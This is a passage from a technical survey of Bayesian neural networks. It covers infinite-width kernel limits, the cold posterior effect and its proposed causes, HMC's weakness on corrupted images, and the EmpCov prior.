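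The tuning helps partly because it breaks the correspondence with the kernel. Above a critical learning rate, the weights leave the region around their starting values where the network behaves like a linear model. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty in the corresponding kernel method pulls them towards their starting values. Weight decay alone added one or two percentage points of accuracy. Combined with early stopping, it added 10 to 15 points for the convolutional network without pooling.

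That network also shows how the limit can remove a benefit of convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so shifting an image shifts its hidden features in the same way. In the infinite-width limit, this property has no effect on the output unless the network uses pooling. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, the wide network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower version with 128 channels, trained with weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly.

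Data augmentation and a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels raised the NNGP's accuracy to 62%, 73% and 85% for the three architectures. Tuned finite networks with augmentation reached 69%, 86% and 87%. The gap was smallest for the architecture with pooling.

These results suggest that for convolutional networks, the features learned in training matter for the predictions, so the limit is a less natural reference there. However, none of them measures uncertainty. When researchers use the exact formula for networks with pooling, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic start to degrade the kernel's predictions at about 10,000 training images, so larger datasets need 64-bit arithmetic.

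### Limits that keep an adaptable kernel

An infinitely wide network has a fixed kernel if its weights are Gaussian and scaled in the usual way. Changing either assumption gives a different limit, in which the kernel may not be fixed.

If the output weights come from a distribution with infinite variance, the central limit theorem no longer applies, and individual hidden units can still matter in an infinitely wide layer. This happens under some of the priors that Apollonio and colleagues studied. Neal suggested in the 1990s that networks with these priors might have a non-Gaussian limit, and in 2005 Der and Lee proved that they converge to a stable process. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría and Bhadra, 2023) gives a practical way to compute the posterior under this limit for networks with one hidden layer whose units output only $+1$ or $-1$.

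Each unit divides the training inputs into a positive and a negative group. Let $\tau_\ell$ be the list of signs for one such division and $p_\ell$ the probability that a random unit produces it. Given a set of positive random variables $s_\ell$, the function is Gaussian with the kernel matrix

$$\sum_\ell s_\ell\,p_\ell^{2/a}\,\tau_\ell\tau_\ell^\top$$

Here $a$ lies between 0 and 2, and smaller values mean heavier tails. At $a=2$, every $s_\ell$ equals 1 and the kernel is fixed, as in the Gaussian case. Below 2, the $s_\ell$ are random, so the data can change their distribution. For example, with two training inputs, a unit gives them either equal or opposite signs. If the observed outputs are very different, the posterior puts more weight on large values of $s_\ell$ for the division that separates the inputs, which makes a jump between them more plausible.

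In problems with one and two inputs, Loría and Bhadra found that this posterior predicted functions with jumps better than Gaussian processes and finite Bayesian networks did. But it has no closed form and requires MCMC over the $s_\ell$, so convergence must again be checked. The number of possible divisions also grows quickly with the number of inputs. It is on the order of 10,000 for 100 points with two inputs, and the method is practical only for two or three inputs.

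Another approach keeps the Gaussian weights and changes the scaling. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, divide the network's output by an extra factor of $\gamma_0\sqrt m$ and multiply the loss by $\gamma_0^2m$, where $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. If $g$ is the output under the usual scaling, the squared error becomes

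$$\gamma_0^2m\Big(y-\frac{g}{\gamma_0\sqrt m}\Big)^2=\big(\gamma_0\sqrt m\,y-g\big)^2$$

This is the ordinary posterior with the labels multiplied by $\gamma_0\sqrt m$. In the earlier balance between prior and data, $r$ now grows in proportion to $m$, so the data's influence does not fade as the network widens. As $\gamma_0$ goes to zero, the posterior reduces to that of the usual NNGP.

In the new limit, the network still makes predictions with a kernel, but the kernel depends on the training data. Finding it requires solving for an $n\times n$ matrix at every hidden layer. Lauditi and colleagues compared these adapted kernels with finite networks, including one with 5,000 hidden units trained on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. The adapted kernels described the networks' predictions well and had lower test loss than the fixed kernels.

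This limit's predictions are deterministic, however, so it can't replace the NNGP as a reference for uncertainty. The spread of $g$ across the posterior stays roughly constant as the width grows, but the output is $g$ divided by $\gamma_0\sqrt m$, so its spread shrinks to zero. An uncertainty reference based on this limit would also need the finite-width corrections.

The two recent theories explain the benefit of this scaling differently. Baglioni and colleagues, who let width and data grow together, attribute the better test error mainly to the smaller variance. Lauditi and colleagues, who hold the dataset fixed, find that the mean predictions change too. Part of the disagreement may come from Baglioni and colleagues' approximation for fully connected networks, which lets the data rescale the kernel but not change its shape.

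### When more width hurts

If adapting the kernel is useful, widening a network should eventually make its predictions worse. This is hard to test because a wider network can also represent more functions. Pleiss and Cunningham separated the two effects with deep Gaussian processes, which feed the outputs of one Gaussian process into another. With suitable kernels, these models can approximate any continuous function even with one unit per layer, so extra width does not add capacity. They proved that a deep Gaussian process still becomes an ordinary Gaussian process as its layers widen.

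With one hidden unit, a model can fit a noisy step function because its first layer can stretch the inputs near the step, leaving a smooth function for the second layer to fit. As the width increases, the model's kernel comes to depend only on the distance between inputs, and the model can no longer stretch the inputs this way or fit the jump.

Pleiss and Cunningham then sampled posteriors with the no-U-turn sampler on six regression datasets of at most 1,000 examples. Deep Gaussian processes predicted best with one or two units per layer. Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer usually had the highest test log-likelihood with 8 to 16 units, and at greater widths it fell towards that of the limiting Gaussian process. The kernel settings were chosen to suit the limiting Gaussian process best, so the comparison did not favour the narrow models. Depth had the opposite effect to width.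 With the prior covariance held constant, three-layer models predicted better than one-layer models on five of the six datasets.

For ordinary networks trained with substantial weight decay, the best width was much larger, around 1,000 units for handwritten digits and between 500 and 1,000 for ResNets on CIFAR-10. With very weak weight decay, extra width did little harm, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy usually rises with width. Pleiss and Cunningham point out that weight decay this weak corresponds to an implausibly broad prior, so a Bayesian theory may not apply.

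The best width also depends on how well the prior matches the problem. Aitchison gave small linear networks four input variables, but generated the target outputs from a network that used only one of them. Narrow networks, which can adapt their kernel to favour the relevant input, did better than wide ones. Adapting the kernel would not have helped if the limiting prior had described the data correctly.

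### When a finite network's uncertainty differs from the limit's

Suppose an approximation for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reports twice the variance of the NNGP posterior. The approximation may be wrong, but the exact posterior of a linear network of this width would also have twice the limit's variance with 1,000 training examples and $r=4$. A practitioner can compute $r$ from the kernel matrix and the training outputs, then use Li and Sompolinsky's equation to estimate how much finite width could matter. For nonlinear networks or noisy data, the equations of Baglioni and colleagues are more suitable but still approximate. If they give a factor close to 1, finite width probably doesn't explain a twofold difference.

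It helps to check first that the network and the limit have the same prior, by drawing random weights, computing the outputs at a few inputs, and comparing their covariance with the kernel. A mismatch often means that the prior variances do not shrink with width as the limit requires, which was the case in the 2021 HMC study.

In a fully connected network with one output and little noise, the theory predicts roughly the same variance factor at every input. Finite width therefore does not explain why an approximation would double the variance near the training data and cut it to a tenth in a gap, as the mean-field fit did in the two-weight example.

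Retraining the network at several widths on the same dataset can help show whether a difference from the NNGP posterior comes from finite width or from the approximation. The exact posterior approaches the NNGP's as the width grows, so a difference that persists in very wide networks must come from the approximation. Coker and colleagues proved, for example, that mean-field fits return to the prior in this limit. A difference that disappears may have been a real effect of finite width, but the approximation may also have become more accurate in wider networks. If the network is small enough to sample, HMC at the original width is a more direct test.

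An approximation can also agree with the limit and still misstate the finite network's uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 units, one that matched the NNGP perfectly would have only half the variance of the finite network's posterior.

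## Where the exact posterior departs from networks trained in practice

The exact posterior doesn't always give good uncertainty estimates, although researchers compare approximations with it because they expect it to. Sharpening the posterior can improve its predictions, and several methods that need less computation than HMC classify corrupted images more accurately. These results may mean that the posterior is a poor target, but they can also come from how people approximated or tested it.

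### Cold posteriors

A temperature $T$ sets how sharp the posterior is:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

A cold posterior raises the ordinary posterior density to the power $1/T$, with $T<1$, and renormalizes it. If one weight setting has twice the density of another at $T=1$, it has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times the density at $T=0.1$. As $T$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the highest peak, which is what ordinary training with weight decay searches for. Cooling is equivalent to counting every training example $1/T$ times and raising the prior to the same power. If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, no temperature beats $T=1$ on average, so an improvement from cooling suggests that at least one of these conditions fails.

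Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that lowering the posterior temperature $T$ well below 1 greatly improved predictions. They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with stochastic-gradient MCMC and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At $T=1$ the average predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. Below $T=0.1$ both accuracy and log-likelihood were much better, and even at $T=0.0001$ the sampled networks beat the SGD one. On the IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that many successful Bayesian networks in the earlier literature had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published network that worked well at $T=1$, and they asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior is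 poor.

A year later, Izmailov and colleagues found the opposite with HMC. At $T=1$, it predicted better than SGD and deep ensembles on both datasets. Of the six temperatures they tried on the film reviews, from 0.03 to 10, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. They also ran the 2020 code on the reviews with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, while Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%. On CIFAR-10, the same code did reproduce the cold posterior effect.

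### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 effect to data augmentation. They ran the 2020 sampler with and without augmentation, using either batch normalisation or the filter response normalisation from their own HMC runs. Lower cross-entropy (negative log-likelihood) is better.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=0.1$ |
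|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps by about four percentage points with data augmentation but hurts when augmentation is removed. Wenzel and colleagues had tried a similar change and concluded that cooling still helped, though they called their results slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues judged from the same results that $T=1$ was near the best temperature.

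Someone who only wants good predictions can't choose a method from this alone, because the best row in the table uses augmentation and a cold posterior. The SGD network of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2% with augmentation, compared with 89.6% for HMC without it.

To see how augmentation could call for a lower temperature, suppose it only means showing an image $x$ or its mirror image $x'$ at random. Over many passes, the image contributes $\tfrac12\ln p(y\mid x)+\tfrac12\ln p(y\mid x')$ to the log-likelihood. If the two versions were independent observations, each term would have weight 1, which is the weight $T=\tfrac12$ gives it. They aren't independent, so counting copies doesn't give the right temperature. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that sharpening the likelihood, without changing the prior, is enough to correct for the misspecification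 that augmentation introduces.

In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) constructed several models in which augmentation has a valid likelihood. The cold posterior effect persisted in these models, so the faulty likelihood is probably not the whole explanation.

### Curated labels, noise and priors

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blames the likelihood for a different reason. The people who assemble image datasets throw out ambiguous pictures. Suppose a picture enters the dataset only if $S$ people independently give it the same label. The probability that all of them choose label $y$ is

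$$p(y\mid x,w)^S$$

so the usual likelihood, which treats the label as one person's opinion, undercounts the evidence. Take two networks that give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. One label favours the first network by a factor of 1.5, but agreement among three labellers favours it by $1.5^3\approx3.4$. This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 3. The match with a cold posterior isn't perfect, because a cold posterior also sharpens the prior. For a Gaussian prior that only multiplies the prior variance by $T$.

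Aitchison tested the idea on photographs of galaxies, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained randomly chosen galaxies, and the other contained those on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling the posterior changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated set but by only about 20% on the random one. In a second test, on CIFAR-10 pictures, the cold posterior effect was strong when training used one label per picture and almost vanished when it used about 50. Adding random errors to the labels also removed the effect and eventually reversed it.

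Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, are less convinced that curation explains the cold posterior effect. They could produce the effect by curating a dataset artificially, but they did not find it in a real curated dataset. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, which is curated, when they turned off data augmentation. Curation can therefore cause cold posteriors, but it probably wasn't the main cause in the experiment that started the debate.

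In both accounts, the model assumes too much noise in its labels. For regression, raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power $1/T$ is the same as multiplying its noise variance by $T$, so a model that assumes a noise variance of 0.4 when the true value is 0.1 gets the right likelihood at $T=0.25$. Noci and colleagues cite Adlam, Snoek and Smith, who found a cold posterior effect of this kind in Gaussian process regression. The posterior there has an exact formula, so the effect can occur without inexact inference.

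The prior is another possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues found that the effect grew stronger in deeper and wider networks, where the prior influences more weights. No variance they tried for the Gaussian prior on the ResNet-20 removed it. Noci and colleagues reproduced the effect with data augmentation alone, with data curation alone and with a bad prior alone, and they don't expect a simple fix.

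Temperature matters surprisingly much for Bayesian neural networks, given that in simpler models its effect on predictions shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from $n$ observations, with a flat prior. The predictive variance is $1+T/n$. Cooling from $T=1$ to $T=0.1$ reduces it from 2 to 1.1 with one observation, but only from 1.01 to 1.001 with 100. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove a general version for sharpened likelihoods: once the posterior has concentrated, the temperature makes practically no difference to predictions, even if the model is wrong. They add that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions. A network can have more weights than training examples, and many weights stay nearly as uncertain as they were under the prior, so cooling removes much of that uncertainty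 at once.

### When the approximation is what needs cooling

A cold posterior can also help when the model is correct and only the approximation is wrong. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression. In the two-weight example from the first section, the exact variance at the measured input $(1,1)$ is 1.05 and the mean-field variance is 2. Cooling multiplies the mean-field variance by $T$ without changing the mean, so $T\approx0.53$ gives the exact prediction at $(1,1)$. At $(1,-1)$, where the exact variance is 20, matching it would require a *warm* posterior with $T=10$.

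The two errors are linked. The mean-field variance is 1.9 times the exact one at $(1,1)$ and 0.1 times at $(1,-1)$, and these ratios average 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression the ratios always average 1 over the principal directions of the exact posterior. They also prove that if every weight has the same prior variance, the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact one on average over the training inputs. People who tune the temperature on ordinary test inputs, which resemble the training inputs, will therefore tend to choose a cold posterior, and this will make the overconfidence elsewhere worse.

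Mean-field predictions can differ greatly from the exact posterior's. In a problem with 1,024 weights where all the inputs lay along one line, the mean-field prediction was almost the same as the prior's, although the data had changed the exact posterior a great deal. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues used IVON, the mean-field method behind the winning competition entry, to train two networks on the same one-dimensional data. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16.

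Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximations under four priors on three image datasets, with temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ and no augmentation. Swapping a Gaussian prior for one with heavier tails made little difference. The method mattered much more:

- The two mean-field methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect, and even at their best temperatures they predicted worst.
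- The Laplace approximation gave mixed results.
- Ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space were nearly indifferent to temperature. Those whose members repel one another's predictions were slightly more sensitive.

Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then consider the prior. They tuned the other settings for accuracy, used fixed prior scales and had no reference posterior, so they couldn't tell whether cooling brought any method closer to the exact posterior. They also note that heavy-tailed priors did help in earlier experiments with stochastic-gradient MCMC. The prior may matter more when the sampler follows the posterior more closely.

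Other recent work is similarly divided. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood for classification, and they list the idea that the posterior is flawed among the misconceptions that hold back sampling. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors were clearly associated with better scores in Bayesian Q-learning, where an agent learns simple video games by trial and error. The agent starts with very little data, so a poor prior could do more harm there than in image classification.

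### Accuracy on corrupted images

In Izmailov and colleagues' 2021 comparison on CIFAR-10, the posterior was less accurate than conventionally trained networks when the test inputs changed, even with augmentation turned off.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
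| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 |

HMC drops from first place to last in accuracy when the test images are corrupted. The cyclical sampler, whose predictions came closest to HMC's, also loses more accuracy than the other methods that need little compute. Some cases are worse than the average. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single trained network.

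Low accuracy on unfamiliar inputs would be tolerable if the model could detect them, and HMC did this fairly well. Izmailov and colleagues used each method's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from those in other datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.88 and the deep ensemble 0.85. For CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with different classes, both scored about 0.86. HMC was therefore slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images even though it was less accurate on corrupted ones, so a benchmark that reports only one of these results would be misleading.

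### A pixel that is always zero

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) attributes the loss of accuracy to weights that the training data don't constrain. In the MNIST set of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every image. During training, the network always multiplies a weight $w$ connecting such a pixel to a hidden unit by zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on $w$. If $w$ is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior is exactly its prior, however many digits the network trains on.

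Under SGD, by contrast, the gradient of the data loss with respect to the same weight $w$ is zero, so only weight decay changes it. If weight decay shrinks $w$ by 0.1% per step, then after about 6,900 steps $w$ is a thousandth of its starting value, and the pixel has almost no effect on the trained network's output.

Suppose that 100 border pixels turn white, with value 1, because the test pictures have a bright background. Suppose also that a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 from the digit itself and that each weight has prior variance 1/5. In the trained network, the unit still outputs 1. In a network drawn from the posterior, the border adds to the unit's input a random number with variance $100/5=20$, or a standard deviation of about 4.5. The unit outputs 0 in 41% of the sampled networks and gives a large output in many others. Its average output rises from 1 to 2.33, and the random variation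 passes to every later layer.

The damage would be smaller in a linear model, because the random weights have mean zero and would increase the variance of the prediction without changing its average. A ReLU unit cuts off negative inputs, so the noise also shifts its average output.

Any direction in which the training inputs never vary behaves like a black pixel, because a Gaussian prior with equal variances has no preferred direction. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, as in the two-weight example, where the posterior keeps the full prior variance at $(1,-1)$. In a convolutional network, the same argument applies to the small patches that the first layer's filters cover. Noise breaks such regularities between neighbouring pixels, while shifting or rotating a picture mostly preserves them.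 In the experiments, HMC did badly on noise and stayed competitive on shifted and rotated digits.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked the mechanism by examining the first-layer weights along the directions in which the digits vary least. The spread of these weights in the HMC samples almost exactly matched the prior, while the weights in the trained network were close to zero. This difference could greatly reduce HMC's accuracy on corrupted images. With a convolutional network on foggy or brightened digits, HMC under one of the priors did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

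These runs used a single HMC chain of 100 iterations, so the exact accuracies are uncertain. The chains in the larger 2021 study also disagreed most on corrupted images. But the black-pixel result is a theorem about the exact posterior, so a better sampler would not remove the problem.

A deep ensemble avoids this problem because each member is a trained network that ignores the pixel. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to trained networks. This explanation fits mean-field inference and Langevin sampling less well, because either method, if it converged fully, would also give a weight that the training data do not constrain its whole prior spread. Their better accuracy may therefore come from incomplete convergence. Izmailov and colleagues had already suspected that good results on corrupted data can indicate a poor approximation of the posterior.

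### A prior that follows the inputs

The proposed remedy is a prior that gives little variance to directions in which the training inputs don't vary. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The *EmpCov* prior for the weights into each first-layer unit is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A border pixel that is always black has zero variance in $\Sigma$, so its weight gets a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the 100 white pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 4.5. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

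With this prior, HMC became more accurate on most corruptions, both for a fully connected network on digits and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for noise and for test images from a different dataset, such as other photographs of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10. Overall, HMC became competitive with an ensemble of ten networks, but it still did worse than a single trained network when the contrast of CIFAR-10 images changed. For the convolutional network on digits, the new prior alone helped little, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues had to add a second prior that restricts the sum of the weights.

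Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped less. It improved performance under some kinds of noise, worsened it on brightened and striped digits, and hardly changed the average.

The EmpCov prior has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. In a two-weight model whose inputs vary only along $(1,1)$, it would give the output at $(1,-1)$ a variance of $2\epsilon$, or 0.0002 in this example, where the original prior gave 20. If that direction turns out to matter, the model will be confidently wrong. Assuming that such a direction doesn't matter is reasonable for the border of a handwritten digit, but it might not be for a medical measurement that happened to be constant at the hospital that supplied the training data.

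### What SGD finds and what the posterior holds

The black pixel is an extreme case of a general difference between a trained network and a posterior sample. SGD with weight decay moves the weights toward a peak of the posterior density, but in a space with so many dimensions, hardly any of the posterior's probability lies near a peak. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence that occurs has around 600.

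If the posterior were exactly Gaussian over $d$ weights, the potential energy of a sample would exceed the minimum by $dT/2$ on average. For the 270,000 weights of the ResNet-20, this is 135,000 at $T=1$ and 135 at $T=0.001$. The excess comes partly from a larger penalty on the weights and partly from a worse fit to the training data. A typical posterior sample at $T=1$ is therefore a worse network than the one SGD finds, while a sample at a very low temperature is similar to the SGD network.

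Individual HMC samples did behave like this. For some CIFAR-10 test images, one sample gave the true class a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0. Their average was accurate and well calibrated because the confident mistakes differed from sample to sample. On ordinary images, averaging more than made up for the weakness of the individual networks.

Izmailov and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on clean digits and tested it on digits with added Gaussian noise. With a noise standard deviation of 3, the SGD network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample about 20%. Averaging over HMC samples improved accuracy, but it stayed below SGD's. Lowering the posterior temperature to $T=0.001$ closed the gap, but changing the width of the prior at $T=1$ did not.

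Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether SGD benefits from a random start that puts it in a good region, which a sampler then leaves. They trained a ResNet-20 with SGD, ran their sampler from there for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. Accuracy returned to its earlier level. The sampler had evidently not left that region, at least over 500 epochs, so the two methods seem to differ mainly in how low a loss they settle at within it.

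For someone deploying only one network, the SGD solution is the better choice, but this is not evidence that SGD produces functions in proportion to their posterior probability. In the infinite-width theory, even an infinite ensemble of trained networks generally has a different mean and variance from the exact posterior.

### Telling the possible faults apart

When a Bayesian method scores badly, the inference may be inexact, the prior or likelihood may be wrong, or the test inputs may differ from the training inputs. Each possibility suggests a different experiment.

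To test whether inexact inference explains why cold posteriors ($T<1$) do best, Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from the prior, used them to label data, and ran their stochastic-gradient sampler on those data. The model is then correct by construction, so a sampler that does best at a temperature other than 1 is making errors of its own. On networks with one to three hidden layers of ten units each, the sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at $T=1$. They also varied the batch size on the real data, and cold posteriors did best at every size. These checks make it unlikely that sampling errors alone caused the advantage of cold posteriors on CIFAR-10, although a sampler that works on tiny networks may still fail on a ResNet.

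If the inference is trustworthy, the test inputs are ordinary and cooling the posterior still helps, the prior or likelihood is probably wrong. Noci and colleagues separated these two explanations by varying the number of training examples. The log-likelihood is a sum over examples, but the log prior is counted only once, so a bad prior should do the most harm when data are scarce. If the problem is instead a likelihood that ignores how the labels were curated, the best temperature should be the same at every dataset size. The results strongly linked the benefit of cooling to the prior.

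The prior can also be checked by looking at the network's predictions before training. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from a standard Gaussian and found that a typical draw put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an unrealistic assumption about photographs. The average prediction over many draws didn't reveal this problem because it was spread almost evenly across the classes.

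HMC can do well on ordinary test data but fail when the inputs change. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues investigated why by adding noise to digits in chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training set varied most reduced the accuracy of HMC and a trained network about equally. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training set varied least hardly affected the trained network but greatly reduced HMC's accuracy. The fault is again in the prior, which gives those directions as much weight as any other. Ordinary digits barely vary in those directions, so testing on them would not have revealed the problem.
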